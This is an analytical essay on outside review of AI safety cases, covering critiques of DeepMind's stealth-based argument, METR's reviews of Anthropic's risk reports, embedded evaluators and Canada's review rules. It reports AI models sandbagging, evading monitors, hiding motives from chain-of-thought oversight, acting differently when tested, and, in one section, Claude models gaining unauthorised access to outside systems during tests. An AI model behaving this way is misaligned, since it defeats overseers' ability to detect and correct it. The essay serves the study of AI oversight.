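The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders had concealed. This was deliberate deception under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could answer that the trader wanted profits rather than harm, or that anyone who fooled a bank's controls for so long must have been exceptionally stealthy. But if every successful deceiver counts as exceptional, no example could disprove the premise, so DeepMind would need to measure stealth separately from success.

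The reviewers fairly concluded that their examples weaken the premise. DeepMind could test it more directly by asking engineers of ordinary ability to slip harmless but forbidden changes past its usual checks. If many succeeded, DeepMind would have to lower the level of stealth it treats as dangerous.

### Weighing the test results

The reviewers rated the evidence on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no piece of it the top rating.

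| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The best evidence came from two stealth tests, on which a very stealthy model should have done better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. In one, the model had to cover up what it had done, and in the other it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would not catch it. Other results were harder to interpret. A model that hides well could still fail the customer support test because it plans badly. In a test of sabotaging decisions, models swayed people without detection 35–56% of the time, but this may measure persuasion more than stealth.

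The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. They also pointed out that a model might understand its situation and still fail because it gives up easily or uses the tools badly.

The two members who did this weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the ratings were not directly useful to them. They recommend the exercise only if time permits. They published no numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. The team also did not try to calculate its overall confidence in the case because it thought the result would mean little while so many defeaters were unresolved.

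### Three counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team argue against a safety case. This resembles dialectical inquiry, in which critics write a rival plan, but it is easier in one respect, because the team needs to find only one serious flaw, while those defending the safety case have to justify every step. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which challenged DeepMind's reasoning without trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

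One counter-case was about the tests. DeepMind had acknowledged that it had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. The reviewers added that tests record what a model does, while DeepMind's claim is about what the model can do. They argued that testing a system whose inner workings nobody understands can never be enough when the possible harm is severe.

The reviewers also raised concerns about human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut it down. The reviewers doubted that people could keep up with a model that works faster than they do and produces more than they can read. They also pointed to alert fatigue and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

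The reviewers' last point was about DeepMind as an organisation. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next, and good results do not show that a company will protect its testing software or resist commercial pressure. The reviewers wanted evidence about how DeepMind manages changes, who can veto a launch and how it trains its safety staff.

The counter-case on oversight is the most useful, because DeepMind could respond by describing its oversight and measuring how well it works. The objections to testing and to missing organisational evidence would apply to nearly every AI developer, so they do little to distinguish a careful safety case from a careless one. But they are a good reason not to let any developer launch a high-risk model on test scores alone.

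Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence has rejected a related idea, the "risk case". But the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases, so its rejection counts less against counter-cases that are used alongside safety cases.

### DeepMind's caveats and later changes

DeepMind was open about many of the weaknesses. It acknowledged that a model might work too fast for people to follow, have coding skills beyond their understanding, or get more opportunities to cause harm than any employee. It also accepted that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, to save money. It said to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". It still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind did not estimate these risks or explain why they were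 acceptable.

The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind, so it is unclear which criticisms DeepMind accepts. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests at all, and said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

Google used the argument again in November 2025, when it reran the tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that this model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. In the same report, it called the approach exploratory and said it had not tied the results to explicit rules for accepting risk.

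In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google added such rules. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google will regularly assess the risk from any model stealthy and aware enough that it might significantly undermine human control. These assessments will also cover high-risk use inside the company. The draft review may have influenced Google, but nothing published shows this. Google requires a new safety case only at levels higher than this one.

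This change makes the reviewers' doubts about the tests more important. If Google finds a model below all of its danger levels, it treats the risks the framework covers as acceptable. A test that underestimates a model's stealth could therefore lead Google to skip the further assessment.

Google has also begun to study whether its models try to scheme, a question the 2025 argument left out. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted in a realistic internal setting, but they sometimes did when their instructions encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. The first finding supports DeepMind's conclusion without relying on the premise about stealth. A model that recognised the test could still behave well on purpose,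 though the study found that the models rarely recognised it.

### Whether standards from aviation and cars fit

The reviewers judged DeepMind by the standards of industries such as aviation and carmaking. Like car engineers, they considered how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how easily anyone could control it. They concluded that the case needed the strictest treatment, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment. They cited a typical target of about one failure in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm.

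No developer could demonstrate this by testing alone. If a system passes all *N* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. A model that failed all 50 could still have a success rate of up to 5.8%, even if the challenge perfectly imitated real sabotage.

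Aircraft engineers have the same problem and solve it by understanding their designs. As Feakins and colleagues put it, aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this kind of understanding infeasible for current AI, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. Reviewers who insist on the aviation standard for the model itself will have to reject every safety case, so their verdicts will not help anyone tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.

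Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the model and more on simpler systems around it. For example, Google could use a conventional program to block any change to Android's update system until two named engineers approve it. Engineers can understand and test such a program far more thoroughly than they can a language model. The safety case would then rest on control of the model rather than on its inability to cause harm. This would not work everywhere, since some checks, such as spotting a subtle flaw in a research plan, may need another AI model.

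Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the older industries' numerical methods to work poorly for AI. They think other practices would carry over, such as logging hazards, recording what was done about each one, and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk. They want developers to start this work during development, because a safety case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the company has already decided.

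DeepMind could have met many of the reviewers' requests without new science. It could have defined severe harm, said which staff would use the model and with what tools, and described who would check its work. This would have taken a few pages in May 2025, and DeepMind could have given the reviewers any sensitive details in confidence.

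## Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct much of what the company left out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given its reviewers more help. It has shown them confidential evidence, answered their questions and revised its arguments in response. Its main outside reviewer is METR, the non-profit that also criticised OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

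Most of the models in these reports were already in use when METR's reviews appeared, so the reviews came too late to affect their launch but could still influence how Anthropic trained and assessed later models.

### What Anthropic argues

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on severe risks, requires an "affirmative case" for the safety of any model that passes a certain capability threshold. No model had passed it by October 2025, but Anthropic wanted to find out early what would be difficult about making such a case.

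The pilot report is about *sabotage*, which Anthropic defines as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data, do safety research badly on purpose, or distort decisions inside a government.

Anthropic then claimed that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began, was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. DeepMind had relied on claims about what its model could not do. Anthropic's added claim about goals is harder to test, but it could still offer some protection once models become more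 capable.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance. This is candid, but it also makes it hard for a reviewer to fail the report. A reviewer can dispute the estimate, but Anthropic named no level of risk at which it would have to withdraw the model.

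By August 2026 the argument had grown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight main claims, and also covers automated research and biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covers the period up to 15 July, and that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

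The August report includes a section on how Anthropic reviews models before *internal deployment*, when its own staff start using them. The timing matters because a model could sabotage research as soon as staff gave it research to do, possibly long before its public release. This process is closer to design challenge than METR's reviews are, but Anthropic carries it out itself. METR's two reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after the period the report covered.

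### Two reviews of the same draft

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR each reviewed the pilot report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review, and METR received the draft on 20 August 2025. Both groups could see evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version. They agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

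The agreement would be more reassuring if the two teams had worked separately. Soon after METR started, Anthropic sent it a draft of the internal team's review. This probably saved METR time, since the insiders knew where to look, but it may also have drawn METR towards problems the internal team had already found. The DeepMind reviewers avoided this by each writing down their doubts alone first. Anthropic could have held back the internal review until METR had made its own list of problems.

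Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. This was useful because confidentiality agreements can otherwise prevent evaluators from sharing their findings with each other.

### Checking the load-bearing assumptions

Early in its review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist* of ten assumptions that METR expected to be critical. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist.

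Some assumptions were about the model. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. Others were about METR's position, such as whether Anthropic had withheld anything a researcher would consider essential to the assessment.

A checklist like this helps an outsider who cannot inspect everything. If METR had assumed that training was normal and been wrong, Anthropic could have said that nobody had asked. A written answer makes the company responsible for such a mistake. METR also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to see the answers, since they might notice a false one.

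METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence about a large company. Anthropic's answers remain confidential, so readers know what METR asked but not which assumptions Anthropic could confirm.

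### Counting the objections

METR graded each objection by its effect on Anthropic's main conclusion. A *minor* issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A *significant* issue created real doubt about a claim, but METR did not expect it to change the conclusion. A *critical* issue would probably change the conclusion.

METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review. The published version lists 9 minor issues, 3 significant issues and no critical ones. Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime, and METR credits it with addressing many of the points.

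The totals do not show exactly how many objections Anthropic resolved, because some of the final issues were new. If two of the 9 minor issues were new, then 10 of the original 17 were gone, not 8. METR had also raised some issues only in conversation or messages, so these were not counted. A numbered list showing what happened to each objection would have been more informative, both here and in OpenAI's response to the gpt-oss reviewers.

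The grades still help readers see which objections matter. One minor issue was that Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as evidence that it was unreliable at complex work. METR thought the two had little to do with each other, but Anthropic's case would be almost as strong without that argument.

One significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR pointed out that current models could be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions. The difficulty depends more on Anthropic's precautions than on the model, much as DeepMind's argument depended on oversight it had not described.

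### From an objection to a revision

The best-documented change concerns the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. People can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if developers penalise a model during training for writing anything that shows such intentions, it may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. METR therefore asked in its checklist whether training had put this kind of pressure on the chain of thought.

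Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say the reviews also supported changes to Anthropic's training meant to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic later published information about the problem when it released another model, Haiku 4.5.

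METR learned more here from its follow-up question than from the checklist. Anthropic's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and a reviewer who accepted it would have trusted the chain of thought too much. Outsiders with only the published report could not have found the mistake, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's training records.

Even after the correction, METR's final review lists as a significant issue the possibility that Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals without writing them down, especially after such training. Anthropic had argued that a model would need written reasoning to plan an effective deception. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple enough to do by habit, but considered this unlikely in practice, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion with slightly less confidence.

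A similar failure apparently occurred later, even though METR's question had led to a corrected report and new training practices. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz of the disclosures in Anthropic's August 2026 report, includes the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". A reviewer who checks a document once cannot make sure that engineers keep to the remedy.

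### Agreement about the risk, doubts about the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk in all five reviews, but became increasingly critical of how Anthropic reached it.

| METR's review | Subject | Is the risk as low as Anthropic says? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Some claims may be overconfident, but the evidence is good enough overall |
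| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Yes | The evidence does not support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July 2026 | Probably | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models up to July 2026 | Yes | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

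In March 2026, METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's *alignment assessment*, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR thought Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR had also noticed some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected there was more. For its own evidence, METR (2026) used earlier measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete and early results from unreleased tests.

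METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable to consider, but it isn't available to reviewers before a launch.

A lack of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until that summer. It took place in a test rather than in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote in March, but METR could not have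 taken it into account.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also said its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

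The missing response matters less than the sample size. If a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all 20 say no, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 had not answered, the limit would rise only to 15%. Even a survey of the whole company would measure only opinion, and staff can all be wrong about a model they have used for a few weeks.

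METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, but METR still considered the support inadequate in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

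In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is more serious than a disagreement over the estimate, because the same methods could keep leading to a "low" estimate as the models become more dangerous.

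In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. However, METR doubted Anthropic's conclusion about its early warning threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. These findings are consistent because the threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

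The reviews do not show a clear trend, because they cover different subjects and METR had different evidence each time. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if models were becoming more capable faster than the methods for assessing them were improving. In 2025 METR could accept a weak argument about a model's goals because the model could not do much, but that reason becomes less persuasive with each new model.

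### Claude's review of its developer's argument

Anthropic devoted about two pages of the August report to a review by Claude, its own AI model. Claude is a convenient reviewer because it is fast and Anthropic can show it trade secrets without worry.

Claude also has an unusual conflict of interest, since the report is about whether models like it are dangerous. Suppose an aligned model would endorse the argument 90% of the time, and a scheming model, which would try to gain people's trust, would endorse it 95% of the time. Claude's endorsement would then score about −0.03 on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for evidence in safety cases, making it practically worthless as evidence that the model is safe. Even if Claude isn't scheming, Anthropic's training could have made it too agreeable, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

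Claude's criticism of a risk report is more useful than its praise. If Claude points out that a claim on one page contradicts a figure on another, a person can check this regardless of the model's motives. Anthropic could therefore use Claude to look for faults and disregard its overall verdict. Using another company's model as well would reduce the problem of shared blind spots, but Anthropic would have to decide what confidential material to show it.

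### What METR could see and publish

METR worked under different terms each time, as shown by the pilot, the October 2026 review and an assessment that METR published with its November review.

| Terms | Pilot, October 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Research assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, other internal material and one check interview | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Full report, internal data, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews |
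| Time | About ten weeks from draft to publication | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff |
| Could Anthropic stop publication? | It reviewed the text, on the informal understanding that it would remove only secrets | Yes | No |
| What did Anthropic remove from METR's text? | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the pilot, Anthropic also asked METR to review the redactions in its report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the balance with public interest was fair, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. This is a good procedure because METR could see whether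 a redaction hid a trade secret or something embarrassing, which readers of the redacted report cannot.

Anthropic's formal right to veto made less difference than one might expect. Anthropic could have blocked the October 2026 review, the harshest so far, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that a company can veto a report may soften it before the company reads it, and a list of redactions would not show that.

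METR had better terms in the November assessment but could publish less of its evidence. The October reviewers had only the internal report, so they learned fewer secrets. As reviewers get more access, more of what they know is too sensitive to publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It said evaluators could instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

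Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they had company equipment and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, but METR can disclose any such removal and whether its findings depend on the missing material.

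Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI has made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). An evaluator who has worked inside two developers can compare them, which employees of either would find hard. But if both companies rely on METR, its mistakes could affect both assessments.

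The first big test of this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their work totaled a little over six person-months, about one and a half times as much as the review of DeepMind's safety case.

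Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main calculation, which used a score that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

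METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 2 times. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in May. Faster individual work may not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

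The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

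Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was and how uncertain the company felt. Readers learned this only because METR had seen both versions and was allowed to describe the difference. This is probably the new terms' clearest benefit to the public.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. There is a real safety argument for the cuts, because if fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing a list of what speeds it up could increase the danger. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

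METR accepted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, had explained why this is a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for words like "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants can certify a company's books in private because they have agreed rules to follow, but there are none for deciding whether a model might resist human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence in confidence to a second evaluator, who could say publicly whether METR's reading was reasonable. Anthropic could also publish the evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

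### The objection that METR is too close, too small and powerless

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, the blogger SE Gyges attacked the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) and answered the title's question "No". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators station in banks. Gyges considers this comparison badly misleading because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers.

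Much of the argument is about how close METR is to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic.

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts *tokens*, the units in which they sell access to their models, and Gyges points out that these are worth a lot of money. METR also has indirect funding links to Anthropic. It grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that some of Coefficient Giving's money still reaches METR through another organisation, but concedes that this cannot be proved. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to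 the company's president, and was one of four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. The possibility of removal gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

METR addresses the charge of closeness in its general policies. It says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and that it discloses the rest in its reports. Donations fund METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that to be independent they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially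 or operationally.

METR's reviewers do not appear to be protecting friends at Anthropic. In May 2026 METR publicly rejected the evidence for one of Anthropic's main conclusions, in October it doubted the company's methods, and in November it suggested that a warning threshold might have been crossed. But it endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk every time. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk was low, and so would a reviewer who was willing to criticise details but reluctant to call a friend's company dangerous. It will be easier to tell which kind of reviewer METR is when it reviews a model that Anthropic wants to launch and that might be dangerous.

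Disclosure is also limited because it warns readers about a conflict without removing it. METR could publish the value of the tokens it receives from each company so that outsiders could judge whether it depends on them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The review would cost little relative to the importance of the assessments, and a favourable result would benefit METR.

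Gyges is right that METR is too small to watch everything Anthropic does. For example, the pilot included only one interview. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found none as serious. METR's entire staff could not have done that search by hand.

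A small team can be useful without reading everything. METR found a wrong assumption about training by asking one more question, and a counting error by reading carefully. Anthropic discovered the records that led to the fourth incident while gathering material for METR. The company might have found them anyway, but preparing for an outside reviewer made its staff recheck what they thought they had already searched.

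The objection about authority is the strongest. METR has so far influenced documents, training practices and public knowledge, but none of its five reviews gave it the power to delay a launch, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could say so and journalists would ask why. But Microsoft's handling of Recall showed that this kind of public pressure is strongest when a company badly needs public trust and may be weak a year or two later.

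Legal authority would not be enough either. The OCC had examiners inside JPMorgan and the power to demand answers, but it did not follow up on reports that a new model had halved the bank's apparent risk. METR has no such power, yet it noticed when Anthropic's public wording left out important doubts. Gyges would prefer a contract that gives a real auditor enforceable oversight powers. Anthropic could sign one with METR or anyone else. The contract could guarantee a minimum period of access and require Anthropic's leaders to answer critical objections before a model is deployed internally.

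## Laws that require outside review

METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic agrees. A legal duty would take away that choice. Canada has had such a duty for its own government since 2019. Before federal departments use certain automated systems to help make decisions about people, they must consult expert reviewers. They must now also publish the findings. The EU and Illinois have since included outside checks in their rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. California and New York rely on published safety plans and incident reports instead.

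### Which Canadian systems need a review

The Canadian duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a policy that binds departments but is not an act of Parliament. It covers systems that make or support an official decision about a client, such as whether to grant a work permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Otherwise, a department could avoid review by having someone approve the system's output at the end. A Canadian version of Amsterdam's Smart Check would be covered, even though city staff made the final decisions in Amsterdam.

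The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire a department fills in to decide whether its system needs review. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Likely effect of decisions | Minimum review |
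|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | One expert |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | One expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | Two experts, with separate reports |

Good precautions can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 49 of 169 points for risk, or 29%, which puts it on Level II. If the department also claims 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the risk score falls to about 42 points, or 25%, and the system moves to Level I, where it needs no review.

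The reward for taking precautions is an exemption from the review that would have checked whether they existed, though rewarding precautions is reasonable in itself. The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is suitably strict for questions about precautions, but it lets a department lower its score by not finding out the answers to questions about risk.

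A reviewer's first task is to check the score, but Level I systems have no reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, assigned Level I to a machine-learning tool that helps staff prioritise employment insurance work. That level may well be correct, and the department planned random manual checks of claims that the tool predicted would stay the same. Departments must also publish their answers, so outsiders can dispute an implausible one. Still, the Secretariat could test the scoring cheaply by sending a few randomly chosen Level I assessments to an outside expert each year.

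### What reviewers do

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out who can review a system and how. Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, campaign groups, unions or private firms. They normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must be able to get security clearance. The government recommends using several experts to cover both technical and ethical questions, and including people from affected groups where possible.

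Departments choose their own reviewers, so the rules on conflicts of interest matter. Reviewers must disclose any earlier work on the system, any ties to the department and any payment for the review. The government advises departments to look for reviewers outside their own organisation and to be wary of reviewing each other's systems in turn, since each might go easy on the other.

Reviewers receive extensive material, including the reasons for automating the decision, the other models the developers considered, evidence of bias testing, and the points at which a person can intervene. They should also have access to the model where possible. They don't have to reproduce its results, so the review can be a methodology review in the sense used for gpt-oss.

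Many of the questions concern the design, such as whether the data are good enough, whether the model suits its intended use, and whether it will work reliably in real conditions. Reviewers also examine fallbacks, including how people can appeal and, at Levels III and IV, what the department will do if the system is unavailable. Other questions concern compliance, such as whether the department has completed its privacy and security assessments. None of the guide's questions directly addresses whether the department should automate the decision at all, but reviewers see its reasons for doing so and may raise matters that the checklist leaves out.

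The government recommends allowing one to three months for the review. It wants the review to start early enough for the department to fix problems, but late enough for reviewers to assess the system that people will actually use. These aims conflict because a reviewer can examine a nearly finished system just before launch, but switching to a different model at that point would mean discarding most of the work. Departments fill in the impact questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They could consult a reviewer both times, briefly discussing the assumptions first and getting a full review later.

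In their report, the reviewers separate minor issues from major ones, which often call for substantial changes before launch. The department then writes a response listing its corrective actions or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. Both documents go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who considers them before the system goes into use.

Reviewers have the right to an answer, but they cannot delay a launch themselves. The official who weighs their objections also runs the programme that wants the system. Only higher-stakes systems need approval from more senior people. Under the 2024 text of the directive, the department's top official had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV system.

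The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. The department writes any summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. The government encourages departments to publish their responses to the review too, but does not require it.

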